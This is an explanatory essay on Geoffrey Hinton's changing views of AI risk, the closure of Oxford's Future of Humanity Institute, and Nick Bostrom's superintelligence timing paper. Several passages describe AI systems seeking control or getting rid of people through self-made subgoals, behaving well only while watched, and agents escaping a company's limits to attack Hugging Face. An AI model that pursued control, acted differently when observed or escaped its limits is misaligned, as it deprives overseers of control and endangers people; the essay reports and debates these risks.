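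The point about copying was just as true in 2015, but by 2023 digital networks had become good enough for it to matter. The comparison of connections is weaker evidence. A language model reads more text than a person could in many lifetimes, while a child learns to talk from a tiny fraction of that, so the model's knowledge may come from the amount of reading and not from a better way of learning. Copies share what they learn during training, but a chatbot helping one user does not normally pass on what it picks up to the copies helping other people. Still, Hinton's conclusion that machines might overtake people fairly soon has held up better than this argument for it.

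Hinton also shortened his forecast. In March 2023, Prakash reports, he told CBS that until quite recently he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, but now thought it might take "20 years or less". That means 2043 at the latest, 27 years before 2070, the earliest date he had allowed in the profile. He told the New York Times that he had once expected it to take 30 to 50 years or even longer. Both old ranges begin well before 2070, so either he had already shortened his forecast before 2023 or he was remembering it imprecisely.

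### How far he reversed himself

The newsletter Ben's Bites quotes Hinton telling MIT Technology Review that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people. The phrase fits his view of the brain and roughly fits his dates. But he already doubted in 2015 that the less intelligent could control the more intelligent, so it does not fit his view of control. He still asks for examples of a much smarter thing controlled by a less smart one, as in an interview excerpt in the personal newsletter *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*. He also kept his fear of misuse, and in 2023 spoke of "bad actors who want to build robot soldiers that kill people".

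He did add an explanation of how a machine might turn against people, which is missing from his remarks in the profile. In 2023 he said that sooner or later somebody will let AI systems create their own subgoals, and that getting more control will be an obvious one. This is Bostrom's argument about instrumental goals. Hinton was still making it after addressing a briefing for US senators in September 2026. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, quotes him saying that AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people", even if nobody intends harm.

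Hinton has become less fatalistic even as the danger has come closer. In 2015 he placed himself in the hopeless camp. In 2023 he told 60 Minutes that he could not see a path that guaranteed safety, a remark Fortune (2024) recalled when he won the Nobel Prize in Physics. But he also said that year that countries should be able to cooperate, since a machine takeover would be bad for all of them. In November 2026 he told Kennedy that there was "a significant chance" of extinction, and that people could still do a lot to prevent it but were not putting in nearly enough effort.

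### The mother and the baby

At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Hinton turned the exception he had mentioned in 2015 into a proposal. He argued that trying to keep superintelligent machines submissive would fail, and that developers should instead give them something like maternal instincts. A mother is more intelligent than her baby, but she cares about it and its crying moves her to act. He knew of no other case in which the less intelligent party gets its way so reliably.

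Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist known for her work on machine vision, spoke at the same conference and disagreed with the framing. She wanted AI that preserves people's dignity and their ability to decide for themselves, which is hard to reconcile with the role of an infant. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, was more receptive to the idea. He saw it as a simplified version of his own proposal to build machines that can only pursue the objectives people give them, within fixed guardrails.

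LeCun's reading leaves out what is distinctive about Hinton's proposal. A good mother takes scissors away from her baby rather than pursuing the objectives the baby gives her. Hinton was proposing that humans give up control in return for care, and Li's objection to that is reasonable.

Hinton's proposal would also be hard to carry out. Evolution took millions of years to produce maternal care, in animals that pass on their genes through their young, and that care still sometimes fails. Nobody knows how to give a machine the equivalent, or how to check that the machine has it and is not just behaving well while people are watching. The proposal therefore leaves the control problem about as hard as before. It is mainly useful for answering a different question, which is what people should want from a machine they cannot command.

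### "All of his predictions have been wrong"

Hinton puts the risk that AI will exterminate humanity within the next few decades at 10 to 20 per cent, according to *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026). *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) describes what appears to be the same estimate as the chance of "societal collapse", which people could survive. The two reports suggest that people repeat such figures loosely. Hinton told CNN in August 2026 that such estimates were a "wild guess", because there is too little evidence to calculate a precise probability.

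Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, attacked the figure on Ezra Klein's podcast that September. He said it was "not grounded on science" and that such predictions do harm by scaring young people away from college. He also said of Hinton, "All of his predictions have been wrong." Nvidia profits from the growth of AI, but that doesn't make Huang wrong.

In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Those ten years have now passed. Hinton had treated reading scans as the whole job. According to Huang, quoted in 董's *黄仁勋：AI“末日论”太过火，安全问题可以靠工程解决*, a Chinese report on the podcast, AI lets radiologists handle more cases, which brings hospitals more income, so they want more radiologists.

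But "all" is too strong, because Hinton's lifelong bet on neural networks was a prediction of a kind, and he was right. Nvidia owes much of its fortune to that. His other famous miss, the forecast of 2070, underestimated AI in general, whereas he had overestimated what it would do in hospitals. That record is a reason to distrust his dates, but it doesn't support the idea that he habitually exaggerates what AI will do.

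Hinton replied in an interview with Leyland Cecco in Toronto, which the Guardian published on 13 October. Constantin reports him as saying that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific. If you're told there is a 10 per cent possibility of a bus crashing, he said, "you wouldn't get on the bus". This is a good reply to someone who accepts the figure but isn't worried by it. It can't persuade Huang, who doesn't accept the figure. A better reply would be that Huang needs evidence too. To ignore the danger safely, he would have to know that the chance is far below 10 per cent, and a shortage of evidence doesn't establish that.

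Hinton also pointed out that until recently people had thought rogue AI agents that learn to talk to one another were just science fiction. "And it's all happened," he said. The Guardian mentioned his remark alongside an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, by agents that had escaped OpenAI's limits. Such incidents show that companies can lose control of the systems they are testing, but are much weaker evidence about extinction, because people were able to deal with the incidents afterwards.

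### What he wants now

Hinton and Bengio were among about 400 scientists from 34 countries who published an open letter on the day of the Guardian interview. According to Reuters's *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026), they asked for an international body to oversee containment standards for AI models capable of cyberattacks and to keep a register of serious incidents that would eventually become public. Developers would at first keep advanced models isolated from external networks, under independent oversight. The signatories argued that voluntary commitments, such as the ones six companies had made at the White House a month earlier, were not enough.

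LeCun did not sign. He has argued that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures, not signs of an existential risk. Huang also regards safety as an engineering problem, which companies can solve by isolating their systems, and he says a laboratory that has lost control should not release its product. The two sides are closer on containment than their language suggests, since a scientist could favour isolating dangerous models whether or not he believed AI might exterminate humanity. They still disagree about who should check that companies have isolated their models. Hinton had signed another letter in September, with more than 100 experts. *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) describes it as a call for more independent oversight of the leading AI companies.

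In a podcast interview on 6 October, Hinton said that developers should have to prove their most advanced systems safe before release, as drug companies do with new medicines. 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese summary of the conversation, reports that he thought there might be only one or two years left to prepare. But a drug does the same thing in every trial, while a capable AI system might behave differently once it is in use. Hinton also said that AI development would not stop, and should not, because it is too useful in science, medicine and education. Kennedy places him firmly among those who want to slow it down, which is compatible with not wanting it to stop. Hinton took a similar view in 2023, when he said that stopping might be rational but that it was naive to expect it while companies and countries compete.

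In 2023 Hinton expressed regret about his own work, but quickly added "the normal excuse". He has since gone further. TechRadar's *‘It might be that we would have been better off never developing it’* (2026) quotes him on the whole technology, though with a "might". He also thinks it may take a major catastrophe before governments regulate AI properly, in which case the argument about what to do with it would again come after the technical success.

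Meanwhile he still does research. In the October podcast he described discussing a thirty-year-old idea of his for an algorithm with GPT, OpenAI's model, which designed the experiments, ran the code and gave him the results within minutes. The work would once have taken him a week.

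## What became of the Future of Humanity Institute and of Bostrom?

FHI grew quickly after the profile appeared, but closed less than nine years later. It had begun in 2005 as a three-year project funded by James Martin, a computer entrepreneur who gave Oxford more than £70 million. Bostrom started with three researchers. Up to 2016 he raised a little over £4 million, about 60 per cent of it from the Oxford school that Martin had endowed and a fifth from Amlin, a reinsurance company. Sandberg (2024) recalls in the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, that staff in the early years sometimes had to research less relevant topics to pay the bills.

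### Growth to 2020

*Superintelligence* attracted larger donors. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute awarded research grants with money from Elon Musk. Khatchadourian put FHI's share at $1.5 million, while Sandberg gives $1.8 million for "FHI researchers". According to The Guardian's *Oxford shuts down institute run by Elon Musk-backed philosopher*, Musk gave FHI £1 million (then about $1.5 million) through a sister organisation, so the lower figure is probably a single grant to the institute. Sandberg's total may include separate grants to people who worked there.

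Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism, gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The donation behind the second grant was the largest in the Faculty's history. FHI never spent much of it, because the Faculty had too few administrators to handle FHI's hiring and later stopped it altogether.

Just before the pandemic, FHI had about 40 staff. The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt ran a programme that gave young researchers two years at the institute. Allan Dafoe had arrived in 2017 to set up a team on AI governance, the study of how governments and companies should manage AI. The team became FHI's largest, then left Oxford in 2021 to escape the Faculty's restrictions and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI.

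Some of the work from these years had wide influence. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a journalist's history from November 2024, mentions Jan Leike, who after a period at FHI helped create the standard method of training language models on human preferences. Owain Evans and two of the young scholars helped build a test of models' truthfulness that major developers still used in 2024. AI Impacts, the group behind the surveys of AI researchers, grew out of a project that Katja Grace began with Evans and others. FHI's Toby Ord published *The Precipice*, a popular book on existential risk, in March 2020, and the British prime minister quoted it at the United Nations the following year.

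### From the freeze to the closure

Late in 2020 the Faculty stopped FHI from hiring and raising money, apart from occasional negotiated exceptions. Oxford made it almost impossible to dismiss anyone, so Bostrom had hired people on contracts of two or three years and extended only about 30 per cent of them. This let him take chances on unusual people, but it also meant that during the freeze staff kept leaving and he could rarely replace them.

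Jan Kulveit, who had led a forecasting project in the first wave of Covid-19, wanted to extend it to warn the world about a second wave. A donor offered the money, but the university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because it would have paid for outside software engineers. The extension never happened. FHI then asked Open Philanthropy to press Oxford's vice-chancellor for more autonomy. Staff told Ough that this was badly received.

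In August 2021 Cotton-Barratt resigned. In a letter to Bostrom, which he also sent to staff and some allies, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but said Bostrom delegated badly, communicated too little and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Somebody else passed the letter to the Faculty. Bostrom thought it was well meant but that it "set us back administratively by about a year".

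By June 2022 FHI's headcount had fallen back to its 2017 level. That summer several staff travelled back and forth to the Bahamas, where Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and effective altruist, planned to give large sums to projects on the long-term future. In the autumn his company collapsed in a fraud that damaged the reputation of everyone associated with him, including FHI.

On 9 January 2023 Bostrom published an email he had sent to the Extropian mailing list in 1996, when he was 23, because he had learned that a critic was about to release it. In a discussion of offensive ways of speaking, he had written that black people were less intelligent than white people, said he thought this was true, and used a racial slur to show how others would hear the statement. In his apology he called the email "disgusting" and repudiated it. He added that unequal access to education,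 nutrition and health care could cause differences in cognitive ability, and that he did not have the expertise to say whether genes also contributed to differences between groups. Some FHI staff disapproved of the apology as well as the email.

Oxford suspended Bostrom while it investigated and barred him from contacting colleagues or doing any work for FHI. In August 2023 the university told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere, and he returned to his duties.

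Senior staff had meanwhile looked for ways to save the institute. They considered joining one of Oxford's colleges, moving to the physics faculty, leaving the university, or hiring a chief executive to run FHI while Bostrom directed the research. None of these plans succeeded. Late in 2023 the Faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher, learned of the closure in March 2024 from an IT worker who wanted his computer back. FHI closed on 16 April.

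### Why did it close?

Bostrom and Sandberg blame the Faculty's bureaucracy, which Sandberg says caused a "gradual suffocation". One FHI administrator invented a joke unit, "the Oxford", equal to the 308 emails it took to get a small grant into FHI's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. FHI also found it nearly impossible to hire senior people from outside philosophy.

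These complaints are believable, but they come from one side, and they explain how the Faculty wore FHI down better than they explain why it wanted to. According to a news report reproduced on the Longterm Wiki, the reasons for the freeze were not public. Slow administration was also not new. In a 2018 poem, Bostrom had praised Oxford's "magisterial inefficiency" for leaving hiding places where something as odd as FHI could grow.

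By then, though, FHI was too big to go unnoticed. Ough writes that it had become larger than the Faculty that housed it, and that most of its staff were not philosophers. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told him that the Faculty valued much-cited papers in prestigious journals, whereas FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world".

FHI also made things worse for itself. Sandberg admits that it put too little effort into university politics, misjudged how other parts of Oxford would take its messages, and kept its informal structure for too long as it grew. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former FHI administrator who became the first executive director of CSER in Cambridge, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". The offences were petty. Staff used Gmail instead of Outlook and travelled without risk assessments, and FHI once failed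 to cancel a guest's SIM card, so the Faculty kept paying for it. In her five years in senior operations posts, during which she was at times Bostrom's assistant, Tanya Singh knocked on his door only seven or eight times. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Cotton-Barratt and Sandberg all admired the institute and had no obvious reason to exaggerate its faults, so their criticism deserves considerable weight.

In 2024 Ough could cite the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) as evidence that a more cooperative institute might have survived. GPI was a similar group that had coped with the same bureaucracy and was "less zany than FHI and more academically legible". It published in leading philosophy and economics journals, which the Faculty was supposed to value. But GPI closed at the end of July 2025, seven years after it was founded, according to its *History of GPI*. The page gives no reason, so the closure doesn't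 show that Oxford was hostile to such research, but GPI is no longer good evidence that respectable habits would have saved FHI.

Critics of longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority, object to FHI's ideas more than to its administration. Émile P. Torres, a former longtermist who found the 1996 email, took it and Bostrom's apology for it as evidence that eugenics motivated the movement. This accusation concerns FHI's intellectual legacy but does little to explain the closure, because the freeze began more than two years before the email became public. Bostrom says the university told him, when he asked, that the email had not influenced its decision.

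Even so, the scandal probably made a rescue harder. FHI spent months without a director who could negotiate for it, and the scandal probably didn't make any other department more willing to take it in. Sandberg's account of the final years mentions neither the email nor Bankman-Fried, so it overstates the Faculty's share of the responsibility.

Oxford has said very little. A spokesperson told the Oxford Times that the university regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided to close FHI after doing so. Bostrom said the university told him it lacked the operational capacity to manage the institute. FHI's own staff gave a similar explanation. Both sides thought the Faculty couldn't administer an institute like FHI, but they disagreed about whose fault that was.

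### What the profile had already shown

Khatchadourian had reported Bostrom's years among the Extropians, the offices FHI shared with effective altruists, and Bostrom's distance from conventional philosophy. In the profile, these details mostly explain where the ideas came from. All three later became liabilities. Bostrom had sent the email to the Extropian list, Bankman-Fried came out of effective altruism, and FHI's trouble with the Faculty arose partly because few philosophers recognised its research as part of their field.

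The profile doesn't mention the email, any serious conflict with the Faculty, or any doubt about Bostrom's management. There was less of this to find in 2015, when FHI was still small enough to run informally. Khatchadourian described the office as "part physics lab, part college dorm room", which was charming in a small group but unsuitable for managing forty people inside a university.

### Where the people and the research went

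Ord moved to the Oxford Martin School to work on AI governance. Stuart Armstrong, one of FHI's first technical AI safety researchers, co-founded a company that is trying to develop safe AI, and Sandberg joined the new Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research. Leike led work at OpenAI on making AI systems do what people intend, and later moved to Anthropic. Oxford said in its statement that researchers elsewhere in the university were likely to continue FHI's work, but GPI, an obvious place to continue it, closed fifteen months later.

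In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute pointed out that leading AI companies, government agencies and nonprofits now pursue topics that once struggled "at the margins of a single philosophy department". That is an achievement, but it also means that some of the people FHI trained to study the dangers of advanced AI now work for the companies building it.

### Bostrom after Oxford

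Bostrom was abroad working on a book when FHI closed, and he told Ough it was a relief. He said he wished he had "pulled the plug" himself in 2019 or 2020. He resigned from Oxford and is now principal researcher at the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, a nonprofit he founded.

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom asks what people would do with their lives if superintelligence went well and solved their practical problems, and argues that life could still have meaning. Some readers took the book as a sign that he had become more optimistic, but he told Ough that there had been "no fundamental shift". Describing the dangers had seemed more urgent when he wrote *Superintelligence*, and now he wanted to describe what could go well. On his website he complains that people mostly spent the years since *Superintelligence* "on the couch munching potato chips" instead of preparing.

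### The timing paper

In a 2026 working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks when people should launch superintelligence if they care only about those already alive. He compares the decision to risky surgery for a fatal illness. Waiting is dangerous too, since about 170,000 people die every day.

The simplest version offers a choice between launching now and never launching. Bostrom assumes that people today have 40 years left on average. If a launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of some 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With x as the chance of failure, launching raises life expectancy when

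(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 97.1%.

The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the present 40, the limit would fall to 33.3 per cent.

The next version lets people wait while safety research reduces the danger. Let p₀ be the risk of failure today and r the rate at which it falls. The yearly chance of dying is m₀ = 1/40 before the launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. A launch after t years then gives an expected remaining life of

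E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁.

The first term counts the years people live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of surviving until then by the chance of success and by 1,400 years. These are some of the delays that make E(t) largest:

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk today 5% | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
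| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only when the risk starts high and falls at a moderate rate. If it falls quickly, a short wait is enough, and if it hardly falls, people die during the wait for little reduction in risk.

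The delays are less cautious than they look, because the risk is still high when they end. If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, the best time to launch is when the chance of killing everyone has dropped to about 19 per cent, whether it started at 20, 50 or 80 per cent. Waiting another year would then cut the risk by about two percentage points. But 2.5 per cent of people would die that year and miss an 81 per cent chance of a successful launch, so the loss is also about two points.

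Bostrom then adds two assumptions. If people value each future year 3 per cent less than the one before, the delay for a 50 per cent risk that falls by a tenth a year grows from 9.4 to 11.3 years. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good as life now, the delay shrinks to 6.7 years.

A more elaborate model separates the time before a deployable system exists from any pause afterwards. Bostrom assumes that safety research would speed up greatly once researchers had the real system to test, then slow down as they solved the easier problems. Many of his scenarios therefore favour moving fast at first and pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice depends on that speed-up, which he does not measure, and on somebody being able to pause. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use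 up its lead on extra precautions, but he concedes that any present lead is only a few months.

He is warier of a government moratorium or an international ban. A pause might come too early and make people unwilling to pause again when it mattered, drive the work into military programmes, or become permanent. He adds that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

Haggstrom, a Swedish professor of mathematical statistics, had praised *Superintelligence* as possibly the most important alarm bell since Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, but the paper dismayed him. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects mainly that Bostrom counts only people alive today, after years of stressing the vast number who might live in the future. He also thinks most people would reject a gamble with such odds, and complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. He would want a solid majority of the world's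 population to agree before anyone launched a superintelligence.

Bostrom can reply that his subtitle, "Mundane Considerations for Existing People", states the restriction. Haggstrom expects this defence and rejects it because he holds researchers responsible for what they choose to publish first. The restriction certainly determines the result. If future people count as they do in Bostrom's 2013 expected-value argument, waiting would be worthwhile for as long as it made the launch appreciably safer. In a footnote, Bostrom cites his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste" as showing that very long delays can be best on that view.

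Still, the concern for people now alive is less out of character than Haggstrom suggests. In 2005 Bostrom published "The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant", about a dragon that eats thousands of people every day. He used it to argue that people should stop accepting death from ageing, and he brings the same impatience to AI in the new paper.

In November 2026 Bostrom again argued against a long delay, while favouring short pauses for safety. IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (2026) led with the 1,400-year figure, though he stressed that it was hypothetical and had no clinical evidence behind it.

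Bostrom still wants superintelligence, as he did in 2015, when he told Khatchadourian that it would be "tragic" if people never developed machine intelligence. A permanent ban is still one of the outcomes he fears. But in 2015 he worried mainly that people would build the machine before they could control it, which is a reason to wait. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* weighs what would be lost by waiting and often finds the loss too great. It is unclear how long he would wait if he also counted future generations. A note at the top of the paper's web version leaves that analysis to future work, "which might never get done".
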